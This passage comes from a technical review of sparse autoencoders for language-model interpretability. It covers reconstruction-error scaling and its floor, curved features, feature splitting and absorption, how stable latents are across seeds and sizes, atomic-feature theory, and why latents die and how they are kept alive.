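Gao and colleagues did not initially expect reconstruction error to have a floor. A language model's loss has one because text is partly unpredictable, but an SAE only has to reproduce its own input, which a large enough dictionary can do perfectly. Adding a constant floor improves the fit over the dictionary sizes they trained, but it need not be a true limit.

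Their tentative explanation is that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, the least structured of which resemble random noise. They trained SAEs on pure noise with 768 numbers per vector and found an exponent of about 0.04, compared with 0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of similar size. To halve the error, a dictionary has to grow about 14-fold at an exponent of 0.26 and about 33-million-fold at 0.04. An error that falls this slowly will look constant across any range of dictionary sizes that is practical to train.

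Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the reconstruction error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation but none for the second. It reconstructs (3, 5) as (3, 0), leaving an error of (0, 5). On every token the error is the second coordinate, so a linear formula can predict it exactly from the activation. Directions that a dictionary has not yet learned should leave roughly this kind of error, which a wider dictionary should be able to remove.

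The three researchers used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted a linear map from activation to error on 150,000 of them, and tested it on the rest. The map predicted 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. They call the predictable part linear error and the remainder nonlinear error.

As dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, linear error shrank. Nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at the middle layers studied most closely, layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model. If it stayed constant as dictionaries grew further, it would account for part of the floor. At the four other layers examined in this way, nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, but there were too few SAEs at those layers to be sure of the trend.

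Engels and colleagues then checked whether linear and nonlinear error differ. They trained a new SAE on each part of the error from a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small, so nonlinear error may still contain features that a dictionary could learn.

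The nonlinear part also affects Gemma's predictions. Adding either part back to the reconstruction restored these predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

A better encoder improves reconstruction only slightly. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder's single step with a search for a good combination of latents. This reduced total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% and left nonlinear error almost unchanged. Using SAE reconstructions from the preceding layer and from the blocks in between worked better, predicting 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error, depending on the component.

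The training text also affects how much of the error is linear. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone and compared them with general-purpose ones. The specialised SAEs had a smaller error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. So some of the linear error in a general dictionary comes from spreading its latents over too many subjects, and training on narrower text may reduce that error without widening the dictionary.

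### Curved features can absorb latents

Both the scaling law and the floor could also result from the shape of features that are not single directions, such as the weekdays, which seem to form a circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as dividing latents among features, some of which are manifolds (curved surfaces with several dimensions).

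Ordinary features that are either present or absent need one latent each, so an SAE with N latents does best by learning the N most common. If the ith most common feature appears with frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the error left by the missing features is the sum of the frequencies beyond N, which is proportional to N^(−α). This reproduces a power law and agrees with the finding on Claude that larger dictionaries include rarer concepts.

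A circle can use more than one latent. In a small experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that extra latents kept lowering the loss slightly, each covering a shorter arc, until there were dozens of them. Suppose the loss on a curved feature falls as m^(−β) when it receives m latents. The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

- If β is larger than α, a few latents deal with each curved feature, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N.
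- If β is smaller than α, dividing common features more finely pays better than learning rare ones. The number found then grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, 128 times as many latents would find only about 35 times as many features. A single curved feature can greatly reduce the number of features an SAE finds. In one simulation, the most common feature was curved and all the others were simple, and an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

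The scaling law for GPT-4 is not enough to determine which case applies. In this theoretical model, the total error falls with whichever exponent is smaller, so a measured exponent of 0.16 might reflect either the rarity of unlearned features or the endless subdivision of common ones. The calculation also assumes that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature, and neither assumption is strictly true of real SAEs.

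Michaud and colleagues leave open whether curved features take up many latents. Reassuringly, when points in their experiments varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction, adding latents stopped helping the SAEs early on. Real features may well vary in strength in this way, in which case curved features would take up few latents.

### Does the same law hold at every layer?

Gao and colleagues fitted their law at a single layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to all 68 layers across Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using the 844 residual-stream SAEs in Google's public Gemma Scope collection. They also measured the intrinsic dimension and curvature of the cloud of activations at each layer. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways an activation can vary locally, which may be far smaller than the number of coordinates. Curvature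 is how quickly the cloud bends away from a flat surface as the neighbourhood around a point widens.

The exponent varied widely with depth, starting high at the first layers, dropping in the middle, and peaking again about five-sixths of the way through. Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation between layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. Because neighbouring layers resemble each other, Zaher and colleagues also held out whole blocks of layers and predicted them from the rest. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together gave better predictions than any formula based on depth alone.

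These exponents come from fits without a floor, because most layers had SAEs of only two widths. When the error does have a floor, such a fit underestimates the exponent. In the worked example for GPT-4, calculating the exponent from the errors 0.419 and 0.299 without a floor gives 0.07, less than half the 0.163 in the law. At the three layers of the 2B model with enough widths to fit a floor, the exponent was nearly the same, 0.38 to 0.40, whereas the fits without a floor gave 0.12 to 0.23. Curvature therefore seems to predict the apparent exponent mainly because more curved layers have higher floors.

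The same problem weakens Zaher and colleagues' comparison of Gemma with GPT-4. They note that Gemma's peak exponent is within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues' law gives for GPT-4 at k = 50. This match is not good evidence that the two models scale alike, because the GPT-4 exponent comes from a formula that includes a floor, while the formula used for Gemma has none.

To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, the team built 150 artificial surfaces on which the two varied independently, and trained TopK SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents on each. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell as width increased, and curvature alone explained only 9%. For the error left at the largest width, curvature alone explained 51% of the variation and dimension 23%. The SAEs reconstructed exactly flat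 surfaces almost perfectly.

The proposed mechanism is that a few active latents can only reach points in a flat space, while the data lie on a curved surface. The gap between the two grows with the square of the distance from the point where they touch. On a circle of radius 1, a tangent line is about 0.005 from the circle at a distance of 0.1 from that point, and 0.02 at a distance of 0.2.

Zaher and colleagues argue that some of this mismatch survives even in an unlimited dictionary when k is small. That can't be true in general, because a dictionary with a latent pointing at every spot on the surface would reconstruct each one exactly with a single active latent. In their conclusion, though, they leave open whether the residual error persists at infinite width. Curvature is a good explanation for why reconstruction improves slowly at widths people can train, but it is weaker evidence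 that some error would remain at any width.

Some of the apparent floor in Gemma, including the constant nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues measured, could also be due to unfinished training. Google trained the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 1 million latents on 16 billion tokens each, but by the n^0.65 rule they would have needed about 60 billion to be as close to convergence as the smallest SAEs. The artificial surfaces avoid this problem because every width followed the same stopping rule, but they are much simpler than a language model.

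### Lower error does not guarantee better latents

All these laws concern reconstruction, which an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 would achieve perfectly without explaining anything. A finite dictionary can come close. In a plane, for example, 100 evenly spaced directions can be chosen without looking at any data. Every activation is within 1.8 degrees of one of them, so a single active latent can reconstruct it with a squared error of at most 0.1% of its squared length. The same approach works in thousands of dimensions, but it requires an astronomical number of directions. Gao and colleagues note that with their initialization, an infinitely wide TopK SAE would be optimal before any training, when its latents would still be random directions.

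Perfect reconstruction can also mislead in small dictionaries. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when all activations lie along one line, infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct them without error as long as k is at least 2. Suppose the activation is (3, 0) and the correct latent is (1, 0). The pair (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each at strength 3, also reconstructs the activation, although both directions are 60 degrees away from the correct one. Reconstruction error therefore cannot distinguish the pair from the correct latent. Switching off one latent of the pair would change the reconstruction to (1.5, −2.6) or (1.5, 2.6), an error as large as the activation itself.

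Wider dictionaries tend to have better latents. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues tested how well the best single latent could perform each of 61 classification tasks, how well simple text patterns explained when latents were active, and how narrowly each latent affected the model's output. More latents generally improved all three. Raising k, the number of latents active at once, always lowers reconstruction error. It also improved classification and narrowed the latents' effects up to a point, but it made the text patterns worse at explaining activity, so choosing k by reconstruction alone would produce latents that are harder to explain.

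An SAE can also reconstruct an activation with low error and still damage the subject model's predictions. At most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation vector on the first token of a passage is more than ten times as long as the others. SAEs reconstruct it with unusually low normalised error, yet Gao and colleagues found that replacing it with its reconstruction damages predictions more than doing so at other tokens. The error is small only relative to the vector's length, and later tokens may depend on that vector.

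*SAEBench* (2025), which compares SAE designs at widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, found similar reconstruction trends in the small model Pythia-160M and in Gemma 2 2B, but measures based on known concepts followed substantially different patterns in the two models. Lamsiyah and colleagues accordingly recommend reporting reconstruction, sparsity, the ability to distinguish concepts and the effect on the model's predictions separately. None of these scaling curves has a point that marks the right dictionary size, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), which compares latents across widths, concludes that the choice of size is subjective.

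## Do larger or retrained dictionaries find the same features?

Larger dictionaries replace some of a smaller dictionary's latents with narrower ones, and retraining on the same model from a new random start changes many latents, not just their order. Researchers therefore can't carry over all their existing labels. They disagree about why the latents change. Some conclude that a model has no single correct list of features, while others think the list exists and that current SAEs recover only its most common entries.

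### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in one of Google's public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B while looking for latents that respond to a token's first letter. The SAE had two latents for the letter L, one active on tokens that begin with a lowercase l and the other on those that begin with a capital L.

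Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, explain splitting with an example about pets. Suppose a text about dogs has the activation pet + dog and a text about cats has pet + cat, where the three directions are perpendicular and have length one. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the best dictionary depends on how many latents it can spend on pets:

- With one latent, the best direction is mostly "pet", with a little of "dog" and "cat". It is active on every pet text but leaves a squared error of 0.5, compared with a squared length of 2.
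- With two latents, the best directions are "pet + dog" and "pet + cat". The error falls to zero and each text needs only one active latent, but no latent is active on all pet texts any more.
- With three latents, the dictionary can represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, but each text then needs two active latents.

A sparsity objective therefore favours the two narrow latents even when the dictionary has room for all three. Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting a serious problem in itself, because both L latents are easy to find and the finer distinction is more useful for some purposes. But splitting makes the number of latents a poor guide to the number of concepts.

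Splitting may also stop once the dictionary is large enough. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of increasing size on a small network that solves simple logic tasks. Their feature count gives little weight to latents that are rarely or weakly active. As the dictionary grew, this count levelled off if the L1 penalty was strong enough. It kept rising under a weak penalty, which they attribute to splitting.

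### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, the general latent remains but doesn't activate in particular cases, because a more specific latent covers them. In another Gemma SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead.

To test whether this second latent carried the missing information, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that finds the direction that best separates S-words from other words. The "short" latent overlapped with that direction only about a fifth as much as the main latent, but it was about five times as strong on this token, so it contributed roughly the same amount of "starts with S". Deleting it damaged Gemma's ability to name the first letter far more than deleting any other latent. When they deleted only the part of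 it that did not point along the probe's direction, Gemma's answer hardly changed.

A simple example shows why a sparsity objective favours absorption. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for whatever else is specific to "short", both of length one and perpendicular, so that the activation on "short" is s + w. A dictionary with separate latents for s and w must use both, with strengths that add up to 2. If the second latent instead points along s + w, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The error is zero in both cases and nothing changes on other S-words, so absorption lowers the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its k places for another latent.

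Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the more general latent was inactive whenever the specific one was active, even though the dictionary had enough latents for both.

They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. Absorption is one likely reason why well-labelled latents miss some of the text they seem to describe. These gaps are hard to anticipate, because a person who looked only at examples that activate the S latent would have no reason to suspect that "short" was missing. A latent for deceptive text could have similar gaps.

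### How the wrong L0 mixes features

Absorption requires one feature to imply another. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that ordinary correlations between features can also distort a dictionary if its L0 differs from the true L0, the average number of features present at once. They used artificial data, for which they knew the true L0.

Suppose feature B occurs in half the cases where feature A does, and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. A latent that points exactly at A leaves a squared error of 0 when A occurs alone and 1 when B is also present, for an average of 0.5. Tilting the latent 32 degrees towards B lowers the average to 0.19, but the latent then no longer represents A alone.

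Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on five features with a true L0 of 2, where the first feature tended to occur with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE from the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, each of those latents gained a negative component of it. They suggest that a latent for French poetry could contain a small negative component of "Harry Potter" by the same process.

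A larger test had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. A researcher comparing reconstruction error at equal sparsity would therefore reject the correct dictionary. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also mixed features but left many latents intact, whereas setting it to 5 damaged every latent. Starting too high and lowering L0 to 11 during training led to the right features, but when L0 started too low, many latents stayed wrong.

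Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, if it has one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the L0 at which a dictionary's directions overlap least on average. In their artificial data, this was the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, it also gave the best results on classification tasks that use only a few latents. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low.

### Matryoshka training

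Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, try to protect general latents by changing the loss. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. The designer chooses several sizes, such as 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 latents, and training requires the first 2,000 latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 8,000, then all 32,000. The reconstruction loss adds up the errors of these nested prefixes:

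L(x) = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃‖²

where x̂₁ uses only the smallest prefix and x̂₃ uses the whole dictionary. The early latents cannot rely on the later ones, so they have to cover broad concepts, and the later ones can add detail.

In the example above, suppose the "starts with S" latent belongs to the smallest prefix and the "short" latent does not. On the word "short", the smallest prefix has a squared error of 1 if the S latent is active and 2 if it is inactive, because the prefix then reconstructs nothing. The full dictionary reconstructs the word perfectly either way, so an ordinary SAE gains from absorption, but absorption adds 1 to a Matryoshka SAE's squared error each time.

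The protection is incomplete because the nested losses add no penalty for absorption when a general latent and a specific one enter at the same prefix. These losses also take up capacity that an ordinary SAE could use for the full reconstruction. *SAEBench* found that Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity but much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with dictionary size.

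### Two random seeds, two dictionaries

An SAE's latents depend on its random initial weights, even when every other setting is fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights.

Latents are numbered arbitrarily, so they first had to match the two dictionaries. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs latents one-to-one across the two SAEs to maximize total similarity. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They ran the matching once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

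A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two shared latents can still differ noticeably. But 0.7 is far above chance, since the best match for a given latent among 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.07.

Two SAEs with 131,072 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their latents. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

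Unshared latents were less interpretable on average, but some were clearly meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to the latent it was matched with in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single training run therefore probably misses some interpretable features that another run would find.

On Pythia, the fraction of shared latents fell as the dictionary grew and as k increased, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs, which use an L1 penalty, shared more latents than TopK SAEs. This helps explain why earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in common. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a universal list of its features.

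### Which latents come back?

A shared fraction of 30% would matter less if the missing latents did little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs.

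They also compared several designs on that layer, each with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k at once.

| SAE design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
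| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

At similar sparsity, the more stable designs generally reconstruct less accurately. Width had a less regular effect than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents lowered the share of stable latents from 56% to 48% at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B but raised it from 42% to 63% at layer 4 of Pythia-160M.

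Gerasimov and colleagues then deleted latents to see which ones mattered. They deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones were active less than half as often. Deleting the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. The unstable latents mostly responded to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

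Unstable latents can still reflect real structure. Infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes describe the points in a plane equally well, so if several features lie in one plane, two SAEs may recover the same plane but different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, while a latent in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

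In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other SAEs. But this shared subspace is much larger than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate that it has 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, so the SAEs' agreement on it is much weaker evidence about any individual latent. They acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable latent arises in this way.

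Stability is also a check on interpretability scores, which can be high even when the subject model has random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared from run to run. The conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* therefore recommends using stability to filter which latents to trust.

### Can more training or a cheaper test replace extra seeds?

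In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs from different random seeds on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass over the data, but the dictionaries kept becoming more similar to each other for more than 1,000 passes. Their average similarity levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries of the same size. On Pythia-410M, Liu found that dictionaries of very different sizes reached similar levels of agreement, relative to chance, if they trained for long enough. Some of the disagreement that other studies attribute to width may therefore come from stopping training too early.

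More training reduces this instability but does not eliminate it. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share of latents fell early in training, then flattened at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, while the stable share was still rising slowly. Both results are consistent with many latents converging late and a minority never converging.

Another option is to train several SAEs and keep the features they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, its reconstructions were almost as accurate as an ordinary SAE's. This method avoids the trade-off between stability and accuracy, but it requires several training runs.

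Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict a latent's stability from one run. They used six simple statistics, such as how often the latent is active and how close its direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. On Pythia-70M, a classifier using all six ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. Closeness to neighbours was the best single predictor and, contrary to the researchers' expectations, latents in crowded regions were more stable.

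They also found that stability can depend sharply on k. About 64% of latents were stable with k at 64 and 56% at 128, but only 3% at 256. Pythia-70M's activations have just 512 dimensions, so 256 active latents is an extreme setting. Many latents were dead at that setting, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable. All of these figures may be too high because the SAEs were trained on the data in the same order, which probably makes their latents easier to match.

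Stability also doesn't prove that a latent is correct. Lowering k generally makes TopK latents more reproducible, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too low an L0 drives an SAE away from the true features even when training starts from them. Different seeds could learn the same incorrect mixture of features, so researchers can't choose L0 by stability alone.

### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues start from the opposite assumption to Paulo and Belrose. They suppose that a fixed set of features, which they call atoms, does exist, and work out what SAEs of different sizes should find. Their postulate is a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis. It states that the activation f(x) for any input x is exactly

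f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where a₁ to a_M are the directions of M atoms and the strengths z are never negative. At most K atoms are active on one input. The postulate also requires that directions don't overlap too badly. For some fixed γ above zero, any combination of up to 2K directions with strengths v must have a length of at least γ‖v‖. Two different sets of strengths with K active atoms each can then never produce the same activation, because their difference would be a combination of at most 2K directions with zero length.

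Their uniqueness theorem adds the assumption that every set of K atoms occurs together in a rich enough variety of strengths. Under that assumption, no dictionary can describe all activations exactly with fewer than K active latents. A dictionary with fewer than M latents needs at least 2K of them active on some inputs, and a dictionary with M latents and at most K active at once must consist of the atoms themselves. Peng and colleagues compare this to a language with a single word for a tree beside a pavement. To describe a tree alone, a speaker would need that word plus another meaning "no pavement", so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient.

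Real text surely doesn't contain every combination of features, and real SAEs are neither exact nor large enough to include every atom. The recovery principle therefore concerns a dictionary with m latents, fewer than M, whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. If L0 is right and every atom sometimes occurs without each of the others, the dictionary recovers atom i, to any chosen accuracy, whenever

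pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is how often the atom is active, C is a constant, and T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, and the guarantee covers more and more of the common atoms. This resembles the finding on Claude 3 Sonnet that larger dictionaries include rarer concepts.

The guarantee is weak, though. If the ith most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of the dictionary size m, so making the dictionary 32 times larger raises that number less than sixfold. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

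Peng and colleagues derive three predictions:

- Many latents in a small SAE should have matches in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
- SAEs trained on different data should share the latents that are common in both.
- A large enough SAE should recover both general features and their specific cases, so general latents lost to splitting should eventually return.

The return of general latents seems to contradict Chanin and colleagues, whose artificial SAE showed absorption although it had enough latents for every feature. The disagreement depends on how feature strengths vary. In that experiment, each active feature always had a strength of 1. Suppose instead that an activation is s + 2w, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and w is the direction for the specific word, which is the stronger part. An absorbing dictionary with the directions s and s + w would need 2(s + w)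 − s, but an SAE cannot use a negative strength. Separate latents for s and w reconstruct the activation exactly, so training for accuracy now discourages absorption. Peng and colleagues allow for such cases. They also fix the number of active latents at the true value, so the SAE gains less from using one fewer latent.

### Testing the predictions on embedding models

The team tested the predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mainly for searching or comparing texts, whereas the seed experiments used activations for individual tokens inside language models. The team trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts, with sizes doubling from 512 to 131,072 latents and k rising from 32 to 128 as the SAEs grew.

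In the 4,096-entry SAEs, 73% of latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. The team matched latents one to one and required a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. When they compared latents by their activations on the same texts instead of by their decoder directions, the figures were 60% and 66%.

For the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of data. Pairs of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, gave a median overlap of 1% and a maximum of 15%. Similar data alone therefore doesn't explain why the SAEs agree. But some of the mixtures overlapped, and one contained all the others, so the upper end of the SAEs' range does not come from entirely separate data.

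The third test used concepts with known hierarchies: words grouped by their first letters, cities by country and continent, and species by biological classification. On average, the largest two sizes recovered every level best. Words beginning with "a" show a general latent disappearing and returning in the Gemini SAEs:

| Latents in the SAE | Share of "ab" words that activate the "a" latent | Share of "ap" words | Share of "as" words |
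|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of these words. But the dip disappeared when the team gave the smaller SAEs the same k as the largest ones. In this case, splitting seems to have come mainly from too low an L0 rather than too few latents, which supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument.

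### Do the two sets of results conflict?

The headline figures of 30% and 70% look incompatible, but they answer different questions about dictionaries of very different sizes. Peng and colleagues also trained a second SAE with a new seed at three sizes on Gemini, which allows a closer comparison:

| Latents in the SAE | Shared with a second seed at the same size | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
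| 512 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) |

The share of latents that two dictionaries trained from different seeds have in common falls steeply with dictionary size, as Paulo and Belrose also found. At 32,768 latents it is 54%, not far above their 42% for Pythia-160M at the same size. The number of shared latents still grows 38-fold as the dictionary grows 64-fold, so larger dictionaries contain many more reproducible latents, but the number of unreproducible ones grows even faster.

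Different matching rules account for some of the remaining difference. Paulo and Belrose required the encoder and decoder to agree on each pair, while Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a loose and a strict count, which makes results easier to compare across studies. Letting several latents match the same partner matters less, since Paulo and Belrose got almost the same shared fraction when they allowed it.

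The difference between the models may matter more, because many unstable latents in GPT-2 respond to fragments of words, and a vector that summarises a whole text may contain fewer features of that kind. Nobody has yet shown that the persistence across dictionary sizes in these embedding models also holds in the residual stream of a language model. Peng and colleagues suggest testing this next.

The measurements are therefore broadly compatible, but the explanations differ. If the atomic theory is right, the latents that don't reappear should mostly be rare ones near the limit of what a dictionary can recover. The evidence for this is mixed. In the larger embedding SAEs, frequency was a good predictor of which latents persisted. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents tended to appear in every run and the rarest in none, but with many exceptions in between. On Pythia-70M, frequency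 alone predicted stability only slightly better than chance.

A larger dictionary with the right L0 should make unstable latents stable if they are unstable because their features are rare. It would not help with features that share a plane or lie on a circle, as the days of the week seem to, if no direction within that space is special. Dictionaries trained from different seeds could then learn different directions at any size and still describe the model equally well.

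## Why do latents die, and how are they kept alive?

Some latents die, meaning they learn nothing. In the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 22 million of the 34 million latents (65%) were dead by the end of training. In Gao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, up to 90% were dead when no preventive measures were used. With two remedies, only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 were dead.

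A dead latent takes almost as much compute to train as a live one. The decoder and most of the gradient calculations need only the few latents active on a token, but the encoder has to compute a value for every latent to determine which are active. Gao and colleagues wrote code that exploits this sparsity and can in theory cut compute sixfold. The encoder's forward pass then accounts for much of the remaining compute, and with 65% of latents dead, about 65% of that pass is wasted. Dead latents also take up memory. For activations of 4,096 numbers, each latent has 8,192 weights, and the Adam optimiser stores two running averages for every weight.

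### What counts as dead

A test can only show that a latent stayed inactive on the data tested. Gao and colleagues, following the Claude study, call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) uses a threshold of 5 million vectors for SAEs trained on the weather model GraphCast.

Such tests can't distinguish dead latents from very rare ones. A latent that activates at random on an average of one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of staying inactive throughout a 10-million-token test. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which trains SAEs on artificial data, found that latents it had counted as dead over 1 million samples still activated occasionally.

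Rarity alone is unlikely to explain the 90% figure for GPT-2 small, though. That SAE had about 2 million latents, 32 of them active per token. If all latents were used equally often, each would be active about 160 times in 10 million tokens.

### Why a dead latent stays dead

Training adjusts a latent only on tokens where it is active. The gradient of the squared error with respect to latent i's direction is

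−2fᵢ(x)(x − x̂)

which is zero whenever the strength fᵢ is zero. The gradient for the encoder weights has to pass through the ReLU or TopK step, and that step has a slope of zero for any value it has set to zero. A latent that is inactive on every token therefore keeps the same weights however long training continues, and it can return only if something else in the SAE changes.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes two ways a latent can die. The encoder's value for the latent, before any sparsity rule is applied, may be negative on every token, or it may sometimes be positive but never rank among the k largest.

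The four-latent dictionary from the first section can show both. Suppose that every activation has an extra 100 in its first coordinate, so that (3, 5) becomes (103, 5), and that each coordinate varies by at most 10 around its mean. With k = 1, one latent is always active and the other three are dead:

| Latent | Value on (3, 5) | Value on (103, 5) | Result with the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 103 | active on every token |
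| 2 | 5 | 5 | dead: never the largest |
| 3 | 5.8 | 65.8 | dead: never the largest |
| 4 | 0.6 | −79.4 | dead: always negative |

### Four remedies

Bricken and colleagues used **resampling**. At intervals during training, they gave dead latents new weights that pointed towards directions the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues resampled four times per run, every 12,500 or 25,000 training steps, in the ReLU SAEs they trained for comparison on GPT-2 small.

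Anthropic researchers introduced **ghost gradients** in January 2024. The method gives dead latents a temporary, non-zero strength, uses them to compute a separate reconstruction, and trains them on the result. The training signal is proportional to the exponential of the encoder's value. That exponential is 0.37 for a value of −1 but about 10⁻³⁵ for latent 4, whose value is −79.4.

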